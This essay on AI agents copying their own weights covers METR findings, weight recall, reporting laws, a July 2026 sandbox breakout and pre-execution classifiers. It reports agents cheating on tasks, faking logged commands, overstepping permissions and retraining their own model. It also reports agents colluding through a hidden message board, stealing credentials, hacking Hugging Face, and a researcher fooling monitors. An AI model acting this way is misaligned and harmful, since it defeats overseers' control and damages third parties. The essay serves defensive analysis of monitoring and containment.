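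*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from the security firm Irregular, describes an experiment in which a coding agent was given a routine maintenance task and had access to the weights of the open model behind the application. The agent retrained the model and deployed the new version. The same model also powered future instances of the agent, so the agent had in effect replaced itself. Nobody had told it to train a model or change any weights. Irregular staged the environment, and the agent didn't send the weights anywhere. But an agent that will retrain a model to finish a maintenance job might also copy one if that seemed useful.

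Anthropic's observations of Mythos Preview support the same conclusion. The model occasionally ignored instructions in order to get around a technical obstacle, usually quite openly. Fewer than two in a million of its outputs involved dishonesty about such actions or an attempt to make them harder to notice. Anthropic saw no sign of a hidden goal behind these actions.

### What METR found inside four companies

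METR's study of rogue internal deployments examined agents with the permissions staff had actually given them. METR had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on the agents' abilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

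METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task, Wiblin reports, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular older AI model, but the account it was supposed to use had no credit left, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that does these things might also start an unauthorised deployment to get more computing power. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

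Agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, set up machines to run more agents on it, and hide this from a casual look. To test what would happen next, METR placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to play a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR thought they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does the equivalent of brainstorming in its written reasoning, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what Rein did.

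The models also had poor judgement about stealth. Rein wrote down 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that a misaligned Claude would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything meaningful.

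METR's conclusion doesn't carry over directly to weight copying. Starting a small rogue deployment needs only one employee's permissions, whereas reading the weights at Anthropic or OpenAI needs a second person's approval, so an agent that can do the first might well fail at the second. But Rein's estimate of days or weeks is also much less reassuring for copying, because it depends on the agent having to keep acting after it starts. An agent that had already reached the weights could finish the transfer in far less time.

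### Where to watch

Preparing to copy weights may take many actions, but the transfer itself is short, so a developer has most of its chances to catch an agent before the transfer begins. Suppose a monitor reads every action and recognises half of the suspicious ones, each independently of the others. An agent that has to take ten suspicious actions will get past it about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that needs only two, because its job already grants it enough access, will get past once in four. Assuming independence favours the monitor, but the comparison holds without it, because each permission a developer grants in advance removes some of the suspicious actions the monitor could have caught.

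Decisions about access therefore need at least as much scrutiny as the agents' actions. A log with nothing suspicious in it is good evidence that an agent did not copy its weights if copying would have required breaking through several barriers, but much weaker evidence if the agent had standing permission to read the weights.

Preparation can take many actions and still be quick. In the Palisade tests, agents took 30 to 60 minutes to break into a machine and set up a copy. Sending a 1 TB file at 1 gigabit a second would take longer than the whole operation. Real defences would slow an agent down, but a developer can't assume that an agent would need weeks for a campaign that takes a human hacker weeks. To be useful, monitoring of the preparation has to raise an alarm within minutes, and a person or an automated system has to act on it.

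Anthropic expects a copying attempt to be obvious in the model's written reasoning, but thezvi is unconvinced by the August version of this argument. The objection is that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites, and didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The comparison isn't exact, because unintended internet access is easier to overlook than a model working out how to steal its own weights. The lapse is still a good reason to doubt any safeguard that depends on Anthropic noticing something in its logs.

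The agent's transcript may contain only one line about the transfer, even as a terabyte of data crosses the network. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs that could reveal a self-replicating agent, but warn that machine learning companies routinely move models. A developer watching its network would therefore have to know which machines hold the weights and which destinations should be receiving them.

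## Whether a copied model can be recalled

Suppose the transfer finishes before anybody cuts the connection, and a developer's newest model is now on a server that belongs to someone else. Carmakers recall faulty cars and sometimes get nearly all of them back. The case for calling self-exfiltration irreversible is that no developer could do the same with a model. It rests on five premises:

1. The copy is on hardware that the developer can't switch off.
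2. Whoever controls the copy can duplicate it faster than anyone can find the duplicates.
3. The copy can get enough computing power to run.
4. Nobody can verify that every copy is gone.
5. Serious harm follows, or a lasting loss of options.

The fourth premise has the best support, and the fifth is the most open to dispute.

### The first few hours

The first premise is true, but it omits that the machine's owner can switch it off. Suppose the agent sent the file to storage rented from a large cloud company, and the developer finds the address in its own network logs and calls the company within the hour. The company can disconnect the machine, delete the file and check how much data the machine has sent out since the file arrived. If the machine received a terabyte and has since sent only a few megabytes, it can't have passed on a working copy. Deleting the file would then be very close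 to a recall.

The chance to recall a copied model disappears once the file reaches a second machine that nobody has identified. It may never exist if the first machine belongs to a hacking victim who keeps no logs, or is in a country whose authorities won't help. In the Palisade Research demonstration, a small model copied itself to machines in three countries in under three hours, less time than many companies would need to find the right person to contact.

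### What it costs to run a stray copy

Renting the thirteen or more chips that a 1 TB model needs would cost roughly $800 to $1,250 a day, as calculated earlier, but whoever runs the copy can reduce this by storing each weight less precisely. Weights often start out at two bytes each, and Brown and colleagues note that developers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB and would fit on seven of the same chips, which would rent for about $420 to $670 a day, or $150,000 to $245,000 a year. These are minimum figures because the model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

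An agent that earns nothing can't pay that for long, but a criminal group or a government could. The third premise is therefore doubtful if the copy has to support itself, but fairly safe if someone wants to run it.

The small number of chips also makes a copy easy to hide. Servers built for AI commonly hold eight chips, so the compressed version could run on a single machine. A training run needs many more chips and is much harder to conceal, and plans for international control of AI rely on this difference. Barnett describes one plan in which states would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none was catastrophically dangerous. If a dangerous model did get out, Barnett thinks it could very likely run on a cluster too small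 to be monitored.

Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, so a copy that rents chips may well rent them from a company that can look for it. But Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in formal records, and that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. States may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

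### Looking for the copies

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect a runaway AI using open-source intelligence (evidence from publicly available sources). They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigation, and listed twelve traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They concluded that detection was partly feasible and worth building now, but that public evidence alone could not reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

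The sign closest to self-exfiltration is an AI making unexpected outside connections or replicating itself across servers. An investigator would look for this in public records of internet addresses, security certificates and hosting companies. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as low, but as high for an investigator with regulatory access, such as a regulator that can demand records from cloud companies.

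Bollinger and colleagues' most reliable method is to watch network traffic to the small number of cloud providers that run frontier models. An agent that uses a hosted model has to contact its provider for every step of its reasoning. A copy with its own weights and chips doesn't have to contact anyone, so the method works worst against what a developer would be looking for after a theft. They acknowledge that, more generally, an AI leaves fewer outside traces as it moves from cloud services to local machines.

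Most of the other traces appear only if the copy does something. People who talk to it might post the conversations online. Investigators might notice odd payments for computing power, or an operation that is as sophisticated as a state's but has a trivial goal. An unused file on a disk produces none of this evidence. These detection methods are also untested on real cases, because nobody has confirmed a loss of control of this kind.

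The second premise is that copies can multiply quickly. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to send over a slow connection of 100 megabits a second. If every machine with the file sends it to one more machine in that time, the number of copies doubles roughly once a day, and searchers have to delete half the copies every 22 hours to keep the number steady.

Growth like this would be hard to hide, because each new machine gives somebody another chance to notice. An agent or thief that wanted the model to survive would probably do better to leave five copies in unrelated places and stop. The premise is more plausible on this smaller scale, since a few hidden copies are enough to defeat a recall and each takes less than a day to make.

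A running copy needs more chips and money to do more, and getting them creates records. If it stays small, it is difficult to find but can't do as much. Searchers who couldn't eliminate a runaway model might therefore still be able to limit its scale.

### Proving that none are left

If searchers have a 90% chance of finding each of five copies, independently of the others, their chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 100 copies, even a 99% chance of finding each one gives them only a 37% chance of finding them all. In practice the chances aren't independent. If all the copies are with one cloud company, a single search could find every one of them, whereas copies in different countries would need separate searches.

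Searchers who found every copy would have no way to know they had. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem even in an easier case than a stray copy, where a developer has trained a dangerous model and wants to convince other countries that it has deleted it. Inspectors know who the developer is and can visit its data centres. But ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips, and even tamper-proof logs of the whole process wouldn't prove that every copy was gone. Somebody could have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. Inspectors also have to consider that the developer might have done this itself, since it has far easier access to the hardware than an outsider.

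Inspectors looking for a stray copy don't even have a list of places to visit. Barnett thinks that if a model leaked to a limited group of people, authorities might be able to stop them from sharing it further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had already done so. The exception is the early intervention described above, where a cooperative host can show how much data left the only machine that received the file.

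A developer can prepare for a leak by marking its model's weights. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records where and when a particular copy existed. They made tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. The changes encoded 128 bits, enough for a time and the location of a data centre or server, along with extra bits for correcting errors. They also used a short calculation on sample text to choose changes that further training would be less likely to undo. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one chip.

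Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the encoded bits came out wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message. This is encouraging, but in the same paper's compression experiments, restoring a stolen model took up to a billion tokens of further training, about 800 times as much. They also didn't test whether somebody could remove the watermark on purpose, which a thief with the entire file and unlimited time could try to do.

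If the watermark survives, it can show whose model a suspicious file is and which server it came from. The developer then knows which logs to read and which weakness to fix, and has evidence for a court. But an investigator needs the suspect weights to read the watermark, so it can't identify a copy that is available only through a chat window. Every duplicate made after the leak carries the same watermark, so it can't show how many there are, and it can't disable them.

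### From an irreversible copy to irreversible harm

Nobody can recall the Meta and Mistral models that leaked in 2023 and 2024, and no catastrophe followed. We could infer very little about the harm from the fact that the copying was irreversible, and several objections to the fifth premise rely on this point.

A copy does no harm while it stays unused, but storage is cheap, and the owner of the disk can wait for chips to get cheaper or for a buyer to appear. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on self exfiltration* describes several ways a copy could cause trouble later. Criminals might steal it again, paying customers might misuse it, or it might try to sabotage government efforts to police rogue AI. Leike thought these outcomes would not necessarily be catastrophic but could still cause a lot of chaos and harm.

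Another objection is that the developer and everyone else will soon have stronger models. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, matching a stolen model after two years would take between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original computing power. The stolen weights would lose much of their value, because many other companies could afford to train an equally capable model.

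This objection is strong for any harm that depends on being ahead of others, such as outcompeting them or breaking into systems that newer models defend. It is weaker for harms that depend on reaching a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen can still do so after a better model comes out, and the danger falls only if defences against pathogens improve. The objection also assumes that AI development continues. If governments halted it, a stolen copy of the best model could remain one of the best for years.

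Bollinger and colleagues argue that weight exfiltration is becoming less central because models' abilities increasingly depend on how much computing they use while running, for instance to reason for longer. A copy on seven chips can do far less of this than the same model in a large data centre. Barnett similarly suggests that if dangerous results need a lot of computing while the model is running, they may be feasible only on large clusters that authorities already monitor. This is a good reason to expect less harm from one stray copy than from the original. But running the model at any scale requires the weights, and a copy that runs on seven chips today could be running on seven hundred next year.

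Governments and cloud companies can also act against a copied model. A cloud company that checks its customers and responds quickly to a developer's call might prevent most of the harm. But the companies able to see the evidence are not the ones currently monitoring for AI safety risks, so Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for sharing data. For a dangerous model that had spread widely and could keep itself running, Barnett cites a RAND report on much more extreme responses, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics and a shutdown of the global internet. These responses would do enormous damage and might still fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. Ordinary enforcement seems more useful for limiting a copied model's spread than for getting rid of it.

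The best argument for the fifth premise is that a leak could make AI development much harder to restrain, whatever the copy does. If governments ever wanted to restrain it, they could start by watching a limited number of large training clusters. Once a catastrophically dangerous model had leaked, they would also have to watch every small cluster that could run it, which is much more intrusive and might not be feasible. They would have to do this even if the copy never ran, because they couldn't verify that it wasn't running. Barnett therefore rates the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

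Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Plenty of models still fall outside this definition. If one of them were lost, its developer would lose money and secrecy, but what governments could do would not change. For a model inside the definition, a few actions are enough to cause an irreversible loss, so its self-exfiltration is a concentrated threat in the full sense, even if any physical harm would take many more actions.

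### When a developer has to report the loss

Outsiders can help find a copy only if they know it is missing. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI laws. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

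Under either law, however, a developer usually won't have to report the loss of its weights. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers exfiltration of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and California's wording is the same. Under this part of the definition, the duty to report would arise only once the theft had led to death or injury and the developer had found out.

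Another part of the definition, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, might apply sooner. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that tricked a monitor to copy its weights could therefore trigger the duty to report, but this part might not cover the kind of attempt Anthropic considers most likely, in which an agent copies its weights openly to get around an obstacle.

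Both laws also cover harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, which can include the loss of more than $1 billion in property after a model evades its developer's control. The laws count intangible property, so a regulator could conceivably argue that the stolen weights were worth that much. That would be hard to argue, because the developer still has the original and the RAISE Act excludes any fall in the value of the company's shares.

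New York's legislature first passed a broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, lists theft or "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident under that version if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. The later text replaced this definition with one that matches California's. The European Union still treats the loss of weights as a reportable event in its own right. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

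These deadlines can be compared with the slow spread described earlier, in which the number of copies doubles every 22 hours. The last column assumes that one outside copy exists when the reporting period starts and that nobody finds it or any later copy.

| Rule | Deadline | Does losing the weights count without an injury? | Copies by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and California, imminent danger | 24 hours | Only through another part of the definition | 2 |
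| New York | 72 hours | Only through another part of the definition | 8 |
| European Union | 5 days | Yes, for a serious breach | 32 |
| California | 15 days | Only through another part of the definition | About 65,000 |

The last figure is not a forecast, since finding 65,000 machines with a spare terabyte would itself be difficult. But even New York's deadline is far too long for the kind of recall that might work, in which a host deletes the file within hours. The state laws are meant instead to keep public authorities informed. New York's office reviews each report and may pass it to other government bodies, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Neither law's reporting section requires a developer to warn cloud companies, which are best placed to delete a copy.

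Some of the most capable models may fall outside these laws. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less. If his comparison includes all the computing the laws count, Anthropic would have no duty under either law to report the theft of one of those models, even if somebody died as a result. California encourages developers to report such incidents voluntarily. It also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition.

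Large developers have to send both states regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A theft that didn't count as an incident might appear in one of these summaries, but long after the first host could have deleted the file. All of the incident deadlines depend on the developer knowing that something has happened, so none of them applies to a copy that nobody notices.

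## How late the July 2026 breakout was noticed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in search of test answers and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There is no known sign that any model copied its own weights, and Fortune (2026) pointed out the day after OpenAI admitted its role that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. But the incident is the best public evidence of how long a leading developer can take to notice what its agents are doing. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the breakout came eleven and a half days after the agents got onto the internet, and staff had seen warning signs for weeks before that.

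The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck on the unsolved tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

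OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a slightly different motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they believed a grader would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

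### Eight weeks of warnings

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report starts on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal service for installing software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access.

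On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the service out. It revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had by then come across it twice. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

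Early on 11 July, they got a Hugging Face server to reveal production credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, they went from a single compromised worker (one small unit of a larger service) to administrative access across several clusters of machines. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned odd activity inside its own research systems. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, which is how OpenAI linked the agents to the breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced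 two of the credentials during its own response.

Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents did some of the worst damage to OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines underneath their sandbox.

Without restrictions on the transfer, copying a 1 TB weights file at 1 gigabit a second would take 2.2 hours. The table shows how much data a connection of that speed could carry during each of OpenAI's delays.

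| Delay | Length | Data at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team's sighting (about 26 May) to decisive alert | 54 days | About 580 TB |
| First alert (27 June) to decisive alert | 22 days | About 240 TB |
| Internet access (8 July) to decisive alert | 11.5 days | 124 TB |
| First command on a Hugging Face server (11 July) to decisive alert | 7.8 days | 85 TB |
| Decisive alert to first shutdowns (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes | 2.5 TB |

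These figures don't predict how long OpenAI would take to notice a theft of weights, because it presumably watches the machines that hold them more closely than it watched this sandbox. But even the shortest delay would have been long enough to make two complete copies of the weights.

The agents also gave OpenAI far more chances to catch them than an agent copying weights might. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Reviewers who checked a random 1% of those and recognised 90% of the bad ones would have caught about 158. Sampling should easily catch a threat with that many actions, but OpenAI's monitors didn't run on these tests at all. The staff who looked, in May and June, saw part of what was happening and didn't treat it as an emergency. This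 is closer to an auditing failure than to a concentrated one, and a faster review schedule alone wouldn't have fixed it.

### Reconstructing the attack afterwards

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most on the board joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help the others.

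The investigators had six days on site, spread over two and a half weeks, and about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read them all themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The analysis used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

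Reviewing one week of agent activity therefore took longer than the attack, even though the investigators knew what they were looking for. A developer can still learn a lot from such a review. OpenAI later studied its training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. The company had this evidence before the attack, but nobody had yet looked for it.

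OpenAI also set the limits of METR's inquiry. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the research model that drove the attack, and the inquiry didn't cover how far security was compromised or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms. It also cited nearly 20,000 posts, which researchers found afterwards, as a sign that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. METR, however, praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming and wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

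METR didn't examine 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This is the most important omission for the question of agents copying weights.

The records are also slightly unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had faked commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, and setting them up left visible traces. However, OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Agents that can alter the record of their actions weaken any safeguard that relies on reading that record later.

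### Whether thirty minutes is short enough

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has since begun requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, in all training and tests that involve tools. For models in its more capable Astra class, the rule also covers every other use with tools.

OpenAI's monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. The company is also working on tools to end a test automatically when nobody answers, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

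Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. This change may matter more than the deadline. But the responders that day did have an explanation for the hacking, which was that the agents were taking a hacking test. If an explanation like that is enough to call an alert false, the new rule could lead to the same decision.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were very open about their plans in their written reasoning. But OpenAI tested this monitoring on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it acknowledges using hindsight to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. The monitors may do less well on the next incident, particularly if it looks different.

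Even if the claim is right, it is less reassuring about weights being copied out. The agents reached the internet about three days before they got their first credentials from Hugging Face's servers, so a page "more than a day" before the breach could have come as much as two days after they had a path out. That would have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face, but in those two days an agent that could also read a 1 TB weights file could have sent it out more than 20 times at 1 gigabit a second.

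Thirty minutes may be short enough, depending on connection speed and file size. If the page took the full 30 minutes allowed by the notification target and responders took their full 30 minutes, the activity would continue for an hour. The table below compares the two periods with the transfer times.

| File | Connection | Transfer time | Pause after 30 minutes | Pause after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
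| 1 TB | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| 1 TB | 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | In time | In time |
| 500 GB (the same model, compressed) | 1 gigabit a second | 67 minutes | In time | Just in time |
| 119 GB (the model in the Palisade tests) | 1 gigabit a second | 16 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The comparison assumes that the monitor detects the transfer as soon as it begins and that the pause takes effect at once. The second assumption looks doubtful after July. Responders deleted one administrator account that an agent had created more than seven hours after the first shutdowns. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. A pause also has to cut the network connection, not just stop the agent.

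A monitor that detected the preparations would give responders more time, though perhaps not much. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from a server. Responders following the new rule exactly could still have been deciding by then whether the alert was real.

Half an hour seems a reasonable compromise for most alerts, since stopping a large experiment by mistake is expensive. But it is too long for an unexpected transfer from a machine that holds weights. Pausing one file transfer does little harm, so a developer could block it automatically and let people investigate afterwards. Without automatic blocking, the 30-minute rule is adequate only if a cap on outgoing data makes the transfer slow, or if a check holds dangerous commands before they run.

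### Whether any weights left

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, the essay *…but have the weights left the server?* in the newsletter *The Real AI* called on the company to show that the model hadn't copied itself to someone else's computer. The writer didn't think such copying was very likely, but wanted the public to demand this after every sandbox escape. Models had tried to copy their weights in experiments, and OpenAI had failed to notice this escape for days.

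Some readers replied that the weights are almost certainly kept on separate machines from the sandbox, as is usual, and far better guarded. They also argued that moving through OpenAI's own network would set off many more alarms than attacking an outside company.

The first part of this reply is strong. OpenAI describes the cluster that agents took over on 19 July as one that supported its virtual machines, which puts it on the execution side. The second part is weak, because agents did set off alarms inside OpenAI's network in June and July, and staff misjudged how serious the alarms were. Outsiders also have to take the separation on trust, since OpenAI doesn't state in its report what each of the 956 secrets gave access to. It does mention that it later moved copies of the research model from their "original research locations" to restricted storage, which suggests that the earlier locations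 were easier to reach.

OpenAI's public statements on the weights concern the copies it still has. The company deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted access to it and began changing the encryption keys. None of these steps affects a copy that might already be elsewhere. The technical report rules out any effect on customer data or on how OpenAI's products worked, but it makes no equivalent statement about the weights.

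Most likely, still, no weights left. The agents' reasoning, as OpenAI and METR describe it, was about beating the test, and a copy of the model wouldn't have helped with that. The amount of data also makes it less likely. Agents brought a 731 MB dataset into OpenAI's environment through the package service, but a terabyte of weights is nearly 1,400 times as large.

OpenAI could come much closer to proof with records of all outgoing traffic, from late May to 20 July, for every machine that held weights. If the total was smaller than the most compressed usable version of the model, no complete copy could have left directly from those machines. The records would have to come from equipment the agents never controlled, since agents could have altered any others. METR couldn't rule out, for example, that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI saved a copy. An outside expert could check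 the traffic records in private, which would be far easier than searching the world for a copy of the model.

Most of the public pressure so far has been for OpenAI to release the agents' logs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked the company to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In the US Congress, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply of 31 August insufficient because the company hadn't published the logs. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The logs could show whether any agent looked for the weights, but they would be weaker evidence that none succeeded, because some transcripts are incomplete and others contain faked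 commands.

Traffic records wouldn't show whether only the scaffold had left while the model stayed on the developer's servers (the hybrid case described earlier), because a scaffold is small enough to pass unnoticed among ordinary traffic. An escaped scaffold could no longer use the research model after 25 July, when OpenAI stopped running the model altogether.

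## Stopping an action before it runs

An agent can send a 1 TB weights file over a fast connection in 13 minutes, so a response that takes half an hour comes too late, however good the monitoring is. Blocking before execution removes this time pressure, because an action the agent proposes doesn't run until it passes a check. Even if the check takes two hours, the weights stay where they are.

Few organisations respond to insiders in anything like half an hour. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

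Checking actions before they run also delays every harmless action. The check is unnecessary when an action is easy to undo. Anthropic lets its coding agent, Claude Code, edit most files inside a project without a prior check, because version-control software keeps the old versions. Nobody can make a leaked weights file secret again, so a check before an agent sends one is worth the delay.

### One action, from proposal to verdict

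A model's output is only text until the scaffold passes it on, so the developer can check it at that point. Anthropic added such a check to Claude Code on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions, which was previously the user's job.

An agent might have to move a checkpoint between two of its company's data centres. If the internal transfer keeps failing, the agent might propose uploading the file to an outside storage account. In auto mode, the software first checks this command against fixed rules, which can allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. According to Anthropic's documentation, if no rule applies, the software approves read-only actions and edits to project files, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

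The upload would therefore go to the classifier, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, since these might contain hostile instructions. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step about whether the action breaks a rule, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised it. A request to move a file between company data centres doesn't authorise sending it anywhere else, so the classifier should block the upload.

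After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method or ask the user. The user can permit many refused actions by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a person who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at Anthropic that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the upload and asked the user what to do next. The report was less valuable than model weights, but the incident is close to the kind of weight copying that Anthropic considers most likely. The default rules also stop an agent from launching another agent that would run without human approval or a sandbox, which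 is one way a rogue deployment could begin.

OpenAI offers a similar check, called auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex runs in a sandbox and has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When it needs to do something the sandbox forbids, a second agent reviews the request in place of the user. This reviewer typically sees the first agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions, but not its private reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. When Anthropic gave its own classifier similar material, the classifier got worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own account influenced the classifier's decisions.

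### When the check fails or nobody answers

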